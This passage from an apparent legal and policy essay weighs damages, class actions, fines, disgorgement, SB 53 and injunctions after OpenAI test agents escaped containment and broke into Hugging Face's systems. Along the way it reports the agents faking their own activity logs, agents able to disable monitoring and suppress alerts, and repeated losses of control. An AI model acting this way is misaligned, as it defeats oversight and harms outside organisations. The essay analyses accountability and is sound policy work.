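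OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT should not limit Hugging Face's claim over the intrusion, because the claim does not arise from Hugging Face's use of ChatGPT. Hugging Face's own terms are more likely to matter, since OpenAI was one of its customers. OpenAI's paying customers may therefore have weaker claims than companies that never agreed to any risk. This is odd, but it is fairer than the reverse, because a customer can at least decide not to use a product, even though almost none can negotiate the terms.

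### Hugging Face's request for $100 million

On the day OpenAI admitted its part, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, on 25 July, he said he had met OpenAI executives and made several requests, ITPro reported. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, which are step-by-step records of what engineers told the agents to do and what the agents then did. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for developers in the Hugging Face community to build cyber defenses.

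OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. But it joined the forensic investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident, and admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams freer use of its models. Hugging Face had needed such access. When it tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

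Delangue got only part of what he wanted on the traces, because the August reports from OpenAI, METR and Redwood described them but did not include them in full. Members of Congress had also asked for the logs, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Delangue has since called for a law requiring companies to publish traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

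OpenAI does not appear to have agreed to provide any of the money Delangue asked for. The closest it has come is a pledge on 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), of $1 billion in subsidized security tools, training and support. That is ten times what Delangue requested, but it goes first to organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Maintainers of open-source software can apply, so some of Hugging Face's developers may benefit. The subsidy covers OpenAI's own models, whereas Delangue wanted developers to use open models too. The announcement does not mention Hugging Face or the intrusion.

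Hugging Face has not sued, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, did on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it acted because the "obvious potential plaintiff" had not. LASST wants a court order against future intrusions and does not ask for damages. California's hacking law lets only the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue for damages, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not offer damages to private claimants.

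LASST also has to show that it was injured itself. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, even though this kind of injury sounds thin. A bigger difficulty is that the hacking law requires someone to have acted "knowingly." The new rule against blaming an AI's autonomy removes one of OpenAI's defenses but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

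Whitmer said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. One possible reason is that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying the company. Nvidia announced the purchase, for about $13 billion, on 3 September, the day of OpenAI's $1 billion pledge and almost four weeks before LASST sued. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it will control any claim against OpenAI, and it may not want to sue a buyer of its chips over a few million dollars. Hugging Face could still sue, because the hacking law allows three years to do so.

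### Whether the request was compensation

The $100 million does not follow from any loss that Hugging Face has made public. OpenAI's own investigation had covered more than 7 billion logs by early August, and experts told Forlini that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Hugging Face's investigation was much smaller, covering about 17,000 actions, and the company said that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Staff time, consultants and rebuilt machines would add to the cost, and some customers may have left. Even so, a loss of $100 million seems very unlikely, since it would roughly equal a year's revenue for the company, which had only recently passed that mark, according to Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI*.

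Delangue's request is best understood as one for a public contribution, not a settlement, in which a victim gives up a legal claim in exchange for something. He did not publicly offer to give up any claim, and he wanted the computing power for the wider community. There is a decent argument for such a contribution, because the intrusion revealed a danger to everyone who runs a computer network, and damages paid to one victim do nothing about that danger. But then the amount should depend on the danger, and it is not obvious that the victim's chief executive should choose who benefits.

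Payment in computing power can also cost a company less than it appears. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin. If OpenAI had valued its contribution at its normal prices, $100 million worth would have cost it about $30 million, and some recipients might have become customers. US law already has a safeguard against similar offers. When a class action ends in coupons for the defendant's products, the lawyers' share of the coupons' value generally depends on how many people use them.

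A badly configured test would strengthen a claim for damages against OpenAI because it is evidence of carelessness, whereas an escape that nobody could have foreseen would give OpenAI a defense. The Next Web argued the reverse, saying that if an AI escaped on its own, the whole field needs new defenses and a large fund makes sense, but if an engineer set up the test badly, OpenAI owes only an apology. Delangue's statements help both sides. He described the attack as unprecedented, which supports OpenAI's defense, but he also compared the system to a leaking dishwasher and said that its builders had made "some mistakes," according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

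By not suing, Hugging Face also gave up its best means of getting the traces. A claimant can ask a court to make the defendant hand over relevant documents. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that a victim sees only what happened on its own systems, while the company running the agents has the fuller record. A judge might have kept the traces confidential, which would have disappointed Delangue, but Hugging Face's investigators would at least have seen them.

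### When many people each lose a little

Hugging Face knows what happened to it and has lawyers. The victims of a failure in a widely used AI product would be very different. If a faulty agent costs 10 million people $20 each, the total harm is $200 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $20.

A class action lets one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If the case seeks money, class members normally receive notice and can opt out, and the result binds those who stay in. A judge must approve any settlement. The members' claims must also have enough in common for a court to decide them together. A data leak that exposes everyone's email address fits this model well, but bad advice from a chatbot does not, because each user had a different conversation and relied on the advice in a different way.

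Proving loss can be hard even when everyone suffered the same wrong. According to a proposed class action over a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, the people affected face a "lifetime risk of identity theft" (Top Class Actions, 2025). Federal courts are wary of awarding damages for a risk that has not yet led to harm. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for this error.

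Many class actions end in a claims fund. The company contributes a fixed sum, and an administrator checks claims and pays them under agreed rules, without a trial for each person. This is much cheaper than separate lawsuits, but the fund may be too small to pay every claim in full. After hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, a settlement offered up to $125 in cash to people who already had credit monitoring. The fund had only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. So many people applied that the Federal Trade Commission warned them to expect far less and urged them to take free monitoring instead.

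### How Anthropic's copyright settlement set and divided $1.5 billion

Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers shows how a class can win a large sum without proving what each member lost. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million pirated copies of books, many of them duplicates. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. He then let three authors represent a class of copyright owners. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal, according to a headline in Mugglehead.

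The two sides could bargain over a total because US copyright law sets damages per work. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The settlement covered 482,460 works, which gives the following range:

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual legal minimum | $750 | About $362 million |
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
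| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | About $72 billion |

Authors received about four times the usual minimum, before lawyers' fees, and Anthropic avoided a trial that could in theory have ruined it. The payment had little to do with lost sales, since Anthropic could have bought a copy of most of these books for well under $100.

No one was paid for most of the pirated copies. A book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration, and many did not meet these requirements. For most general-interest and university press books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past conduct, but kept any claims over the company's later conduct or its models' outputs.

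Victims of an AI accident would usually have no such schedule of set amounts to claim. California has one for data breaches, under which each affected person can claim at least $100 without proof of loss, but the claim is against a business that failed to protect personal information it held. If the July agents had stolen such information from Hugging Face, its users could have used this law more easily against Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, than against OpenAI.

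### Losses that money cannot restore

Compensation works best when money can replace what the victim lost. Hugging Face could replace a machine or an access token, but once the agents had downloaded its private source code, it could not make that code secret again and would have to trust OpenAI to delete every copy. A person whose medical history or private messages had been downloaded would be in the same position.

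Compensation also doesn't help people who were only put at risk, such as the developers whose software the agents could have corrupted. However, some scholars favor punitive damages in such cases.

The limits of compensation are clearest when someone dies. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT caused his suicide. If they win, California law will compensate them for the companionship and support they lost but award nothing for the years their son would have lived.

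## The case for fines and surrendered profits

Damages go to people who sue and can prove a loss, so they do not cover the wider cost of the July intrusion, which gave everyone with a computer network a reason to spend more on defenses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. If a million organizations each spent an extra $500 on security, they would lose $500 million in total, but a court would almost certainly not make OpenAI reimburse them, because the company's agents never touched their systems.

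Supporters of fines argue that the state has to make carelessness unprofitable. Officials can penalize a company for creating a danger before anyone gets hurt. Without that threat, a company that skips safeguards saves money that its more careful competitors spend, and it pays only if a victim suffers a loss, traces it to the company and sues.

### How large a fine has to be

The standard rule comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker founded in a 1968 paper. A company that expects to escape punishment most of the time will treat a fine as smaller than it is. If p is the chance of a sanction and F is the fine, the company expects to pay p × F. To make it take the whole harm H into account, the state needs p × F = H, so the fine should be:

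F = H / p

Suppose a company's careless test does $10 million of harm, and authorities sanction one such case in four. With a $10 million fine, the company expects to pay $2.5 million, so it will not spend $6 million on a precaution that would prevent the whole loss. A $40 million fine raises the expected cost to $10 million, which makes the precaution worth buying. If the company also has to pay its victims $10 million whenever it is caught, the fine should be $30 million, because deterrence depends on the total it pays.

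The chance of a sanction is hard to estimate because authorities do not know how many cases they have missed. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, which allows a rough estimate. If every disclosed incident led to a sanction and no hidden one did, the chance would be about one in three, and the fine should be about three times the harm. The real chance is probably much lower, because hardly any of these incidents has led to a sanction.

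The same formula supports leniency toward a company that promptly reports its own failure. Reporting makes a sanction close to certain, so a fine of $10 million would be enough in the example. OpenAI has a weak claim to this discount because it found its connection to the intrusion only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

A near miss can also justify a fine. If a test has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, its expected harm is $10 million. If the state catches every case, it could charge $10 million each time a company runs such a test, or $1 billion when the disaster happens. In theory, either would deter equally well, but charging both in full would count the same harm twice. Charging for the risk is better if the company could never pay $1 billion, and it gives the company a reason to change before a disaster happens. However, someone has to estimate the probability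 of disaster, and for a new kind of AI system that estimate is close to a guess.

Punitive damages in private lawsuits could follow the same formula, but the US Constitution limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. If only one case in 20 leads to a sanction, the formula requires punitive damages of 19 times the compensatory damages. Civil penalties are not bound by that ratio, which is a good reason to leave rarely detected misconduct to the state.

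### Taking the gain instead

Disgorgement takes away what the company gained from its misconduct, regardless of what anyone else lost. It rests on the idea that nobody should profit from a wrong, and a court can order it without adding up the losses of scattered victims.

Disgorgement, the surrender of profits from misconduct, is a weak deterrent on its own. Suppose that skipping monitoring saves a company $2 million and causes $10 million of harm. If authorities take back the $2 million in one case out of four, the company loses $500,000 on average and keeps $1.5 million. Disgorgement removes the incentive only if authorities catch every violator, and even then the company breaks even. States therefore usually seek civil penalties as well.

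In 1994, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out another weakness of penalties based on a company's gain. If a court estimates a $2 million gain at $1.9 million, the company keeps $100,000 and still has a reason to cause $10 million of harm. A court that bases the penalty on harm can be wrong by several million dollars and still deter the company.

Disgorgement works better against deception. If a company makes $60 million by misleading customers who lose $10 million, a fine equal to the harm leaves it $50 million richer. Lying has no benefits worth preserving, so taking all of the gain is safe. The claims that OpenAI misled people about its safety therefore suit disgorgement better than the intrusion does.

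OpenAI's gain from the July tests is unclear. It was not selling the main research model, so the most obvious gain is the money it saved on monitoring, which was probably small. Any time it saved may have been worth much more. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, for example, alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat an announcement by Google, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week, according to PPC Land (2026). To calculate the profit from that decision, a court would have to work out how much of OpenAI's later income came from launching early.

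### The maximum penalties

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its revenue was about $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Revenue has probably grown since, which would make the fixed amounts below an even smaller share of it.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Compared with $24 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.004%, or about 22 minutes of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.004% and 0.0125% |
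| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $720 million |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 10% for a million violations |
| Florida's consumer-protection law | $10,000 per willful violation | About 42% for a million violations |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

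The California cap is low by the deterrence formula. With a one-in-four chance of a sanction, a $1 million fine is large enough only for a violation that does up to $250,000 of harm. SB 53 is mainly about disasters that cost more than $1 billion, for which the formula would call for a fine of more than $4 billion. In the law's defense, its penalties are for failures such as a missing report, and a company that caused a disaster would face other claims too. But a company can gain a lot by omitting a report. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised. If a model brings in $10 million a day, waiting one extra day to finish an assessment costs the company ten times the maximum fine.

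Legislators chose these low caps. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature originally approved $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's governor signed the bill on condition of a negotiated amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied the most serious penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of that cost, so a developer that had spent $500 million on computing power for training could have owed $50 million.

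Of the three AI laws in the table, only the European one has a cap on fines that rises with the company's revenue. On 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion, the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines. It must calculate the cap from the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum fine for a fast-growing company will be a smaller share of its current revenue. The rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear how far they cover an unreleased prototype.

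### Fines that grow with the number of users

State consumer laws are much older than SB 53 and set much smaller penalties per violation, but they can produce far larger total penalties. California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If a misleading safety claim counts as one violation for each person it reached, a claim that reached a million people could bring a penalty of up to $2.5 billion.

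The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. The totals below all use $2,500 per violation, and the audience size in the last row is an assumption.

| One violation for each... | Number | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Action that Hugging Face recovered from its records | 17,600 | $44 million |
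| Person who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

These totals depend far more on the size of the audience than on the damage. A startup with 1,000 users that made the same false promise and ran the same reckless test would face a maximum of $2.5 million. Tying the penalty to the number of users makes some sense, because a company with more users usually earns more from a false promise. But most people who read a sentence about safety on OpenAI's website did not lose anything close to $2,500.

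Judges can correct for this. In California, the $2,500 is a maximum, and the judge must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and the company's assets and net worth. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court interprets as fines grossly out of proportion to the offense.

California accused Johnson & Johnson of hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. In 2020 a judge counted about 275,000 violations, mostly pieces of marketing material, and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court cut this to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales representatives told doctors. The company still had to pay the rest without the state proving what each patient had lost. Courts would scrutinize a multibillion-dollar total against OpenAI much more closely, especially if the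 state could show little actual harm.

### Why SB 53 probably did not cover the July intrusion

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, six months before the intrusion. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
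- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means, roughly, that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt in July and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. That rule exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exemption too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

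The agents did deceive OpenAI. They faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California would still have to show that this meant a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a vague standard that no court has interpreted. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He said this about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the question was more open than his answer suggested.

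The legislature deliberately left out most near misses. Amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly analysis. California limited reports of hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

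A company can break SB 53 without having a reportable incident, by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or by failing to follow its own published safety framework. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies, which sounds similar to the second violation, but he sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws do not require him to prove a risk of catastrophe, and they let him seek a penalty for each of many small violations.

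### What the states are asking for

Kentucky began the current series of state lawsuits over AI chatbots in January 2026 by suing the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky is seeking civil penalties, a permanent injunction and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct. Two lawyers who defend companies in such cases wrote in the article that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer laws.

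In its June suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks disgorgement, up to $10,000 per willful violation, and triple and punitive damages. Under Florida law, a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, even if it did not.

Florida's complaint alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, and that OpenAI collects their personal information without their parents' consent. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or less than 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Florida also blames ChatGPT for suicides, mass shootings and declining mental abilities, but it will be hard to prove that the product caused them. Civil penalties avoid much of this difficulty because they punish the deceptive practice itself, so Florida could lose most of its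 claims for damages and still collect a large fine.

California's suit is the first by a state over the July intrusion. It seeks civil penalties and, as Boone reported, any profits from the practices the state calls risky. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. If that is true, OpenAI made a sanction less likely, so the deterrence formula would justify a larger fine.

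### Whether fines change conduct

Few AI companies have paid a large fine, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied safety inspections of Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005. In the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, injuries fell by an average of 19–24% a year. Inspections without a penalty had no measurable effect. This suggests that the fine itself mattered, although inspectors did not fine workplaces at random, and the worst ones may have had more room to improve. The effect did not appear at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which makes the result harder to apply to a company as large as OpenAI.

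Fines can also influence companies that do not pay them. In a study of water pollution by US pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that a fine on one mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills now took the regulator seriously. A fine on OpenAI could similarly have its greatest effect on Anthropic, Google or Meta. But the mills had to measure and report their pollution regularly, so regulators could easily spot a violation. An AI developer's internal tests are much harder to observe, and a company has less reason to fear a fine if its next failure will probably stay hidden.

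A small fine may increase the conduct it is meant to deter. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000, six of ten Israeli day-care centers began charging parents about $3 for collecting a child late. Late pickups roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service, and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The experiment involved parents rather than corporations, but an executive whose company has $24 billion in revenue could easily start to think of a fine capped at $1 million as a fee.

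Large fines have failed to stop some companies from reoffending. In 2021 a senior US Justice Department official said that 10–20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. This does not prove that fines are useless, since nobody knows how often those companies would have broken the law without them, and big companies have more opportunities to offend.

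The most famous example is Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order on privacy. The fine was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year and by far the largest of its kind. When the news came out on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2%. In 2023 the agency accused the company of also violating the new order that came with the settlement.

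The rise in Facebook's share price does not prove that the fine was painless, though critics often cite it as proof. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected most of the cost. Investors were probably relieved that the settlement was final and left the business model mostly alone. The $5 billion was a real loss, but shareholders evidently thought the company could absorb it without changing how it made money.

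Investors' reactions also depend on who was harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied announcements of fines on British companies and found that the companies' market value fell, on average, by about nine times the fine. They attributed most of the fall to lost reputation. Share prices fell only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, and may have risen slightly when it had hurt outsiders. Most of the damage in July fell on outsiders, so if the same pattern holds for AI, the developer will not be punished by a fall in its share price, and nearly all the punishment will have to come from the fine.

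### Whether shareholders and customers pay instead

The usual objection is that a fine takes money from people who did nothing wrong, because shareholders lose value and customers pay higher prices.

A company mostly cannot pass a fine for past conduct on to its customers. Suppose OpenAI had 50 million subscribers and tried to recover a $2.5 billion fine by charging each of them an extra $50. Some would move to Anthropic or Google, which had no fine to recover. The fine does not make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so the price that earned the most before the fine will still earn the most afterward. Prices might rise if every developer expected to pay for future accidents, but the increase would reflect a real cost of the product, and safer companies could charge less.

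It is harder to decide whether shareholders should bear the loss. They benefit when a company saves money on safety, so it is fair that they lose when this goes wrong, and at most companies they can press the board to do better. At OpenAI they have much less influence because the foundation chooses the directors. But OpenAI's employees own many shares, so part of the loss would fall on people who run the tests. Penalties on individuals still matter, because a fine of 0.3% of the company's value will not frighten many of these employees.

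In 1981, the law professor John Coffee suggested instead that a company could pay its fine in newly issued shares, which would reduce the value of existing shares. The company would keep the cash it needs for wages and safety work, and managers who own shares could not avoid the loss by cutting other people's budgets. For a company worth $850 billion, a $2.5 billion fine would give the state about 0.3% of the shares. But this would create a conflict of interest for California, which would profit from OpenAI's faster growth while being responsible for policing it.

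## The case for court orders that change or halt operations

A fine of any size would leave OpenAI free to run its next dangerous test the same way as the last one. Fines and damages also come after the harm, and they make tests safer only if executives expect them and take more care. A court can instead order a company to monitor its tests, or to stop them until it can contain its agents. Supporters prefer such orders because they can remove the cause of an accident before it happens.

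In 1984 Steven Shavell argued that liability after an accident works better than safety rules when a company understands the risk better than officials do, because it can then choose the cheapest precaution. He favored rules when the company could not pay for the worst accident, or would probably never be sued over it. Both arguments apply to OpenAI. It knows much more about its models than any judge does, but some disasters would cost more than the company is worth, and most of its alleged losses of control never became public. Shavell thought liability and rules generally work best together, and California is asking for both.

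Suppose a company worth $850 billion wants to run a test that will earn it $1 billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, twice what the test earns. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $850 million, less than the test earns, and it goes ahead. A larger fine after the disaster would not change this, but a judge could forbid the test until the company had reduced the risk.

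### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit also names 100 "Does," placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. Unlike Florida, California has not named Sam Altman. The state argues that OpenAI broke the law by testing dangerous models without oversight and by misleading people about its safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

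Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, deliberately removed safeguards while training and testing them, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also writes that since July, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks on targets other than Hugging Face, including code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. If this is right, the July intrusion was part of a pattern. But the 80 or more losses of control he counts could range from a brief unauthorized connection to a serious break-in, and the total is not enough to tell how many were dangerous.

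Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's timeline, however, the company found the connection itself. The difference matters little in law, because in both versions OpenAI failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

Bonta wants an injunction and "abatement," which means removing a public danger, as well as civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the practices in question. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the state is seeking damages, but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and court-ordered relief.

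OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. His complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI is a weak defense, because similar conduct by other companies would not excuse OpenAI's. It is a better argument about the remedy, since an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run similar tests.

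A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond in court after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. Bonta defended the case in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the state must prove about deception

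California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it does not have to show that anyone believed them or lost money.

California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not use its monitoring software on the July tests. If its statements were as definite as Bonta's paraphrase, the admission is strong evidence that they were false. If it promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it can argue that the word was too vague to be false.

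Winning its deception claim might do little to help California make OpenAI's tests safer. A judge could order OpenAI to stop making misleading claims, and OpenAI could comply by promising less. The ban on unfair practices might cover the tests themselves, but courts have disagreed about what "unfair" means. California therefore depends heavily on its other claim, public nuisance, to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

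### Whether a risk can be a public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. In California, it must affect a considerable number of people, and the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing it. An official can then ask a judge to order its removal without proving what any individual lost.

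States have tried to extend this old idea to modern products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay into a fund to make houses safe, including houses where no child had yet been poisoned, and later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law does not cover the making and selling of lawful products, and warned that liability would otherwise have no limit.

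California's claim avoids part of the Oklahoma court's objection because it concerns OpenAI's own operations. The agents attacked Hugging Face from tests that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI looks more like a factory that leaks chemicals than a drug company whose customers misuse its product. If California wins, the remedy could follow the lead paint case, with a fund to help hospitals or local governments protect their networks. The fund could not repay them for what they had already spent.

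The strongest challenge to the claim is that the worst harms have not happened. Barmann reported that California fears agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions." In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared that jet-fuel tanks at a nearby airport would explode, because fear of a future injury was not enough. But courts have treated explosives stored in a town as a public nuisance before any explosion.

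OpenAI's tests fall between these examples. Its agents have repeatedly escaped and broken into other organizations' systems, so another escape is a realistic danger. It is much less certain that the next one would reach a hospital. California also has to explain why a few known victims amount to a considerable number of people. It can answer that the tests endanger everyone with a networked computer, but the same reasoning might make any company that sells insecure software a public nuisance.

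The danger must also be continuing. Judges rarely issue an injunction over conduct that has ended unless it will probably happen again. OpenAI's best argument against an order is that it has shut down the research models involved and now requires monitoring for tests of this kind on similar models.

California's best reply is to cite OpenAI's own research. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A judge reading those findings could reasonably doubt that OpenAI has solved the problem.

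### Orders before a trial

A trial could be years away, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced its current models several times. A temporary injunction can restrict a defendant in the meantime. In California, a public body can get one somewhat more easily if it sues under a law that provides for injunctions. If it shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public from waiting outweighs the harm to the company from the order. The company can respond that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the two harms.

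This favors modest requests. OpenAI could plausibly argue that a complete halt to its research would put it permanently behind Anthropic and Google, but that argument would be hard to make against an order to keep monitoring on, since OpenAI says it already does this.

Florida is also seeking court orders against OpenAI, but over ChatGPT rather than the intrusion. The state's Attorney General has asked a court to ban the challenged practices in Florida and end what he calls a public nuisance. He also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

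A Florida judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction generally asks whether the state will probably win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and whether the order would serve the public. Florida can show urgency more easily than California, because people use ChatGPT every day. The order on children's data is the most promising, because a judge can state exactly what OpenAI must stop doing without first deciding what caused a suicide.

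### Writing an order that a court can enforce

An order to "test safely" would be nearly useless because it would be too vague to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data security program. The judges objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific act, so no court could have decided whether the company was obeying it. An order against OpenAI would have to specify the kinds of test it covers and what the company must do before and during each one.

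The fines for disobeying a court order are small. California can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under its Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. OpenAI earns $6,000 in about eight seconds. A judge can apply more pressure by jailing someone who can carry out an order but refuses, or by making the order stricter.

The table lists six measures from mildest to most severe.

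| Measure | Who could order it | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting every escape | A legislature or court, or the FTC through a settlement | Compare the reports with internal logs and employees' accounts |
| Outside monitor | A court, or an agency through a settlement | Have the monitor tell the judge or agency about any refusal to cooperate |
| Approval before certain tests | A legislature or court | Match each approval with records of computing use |
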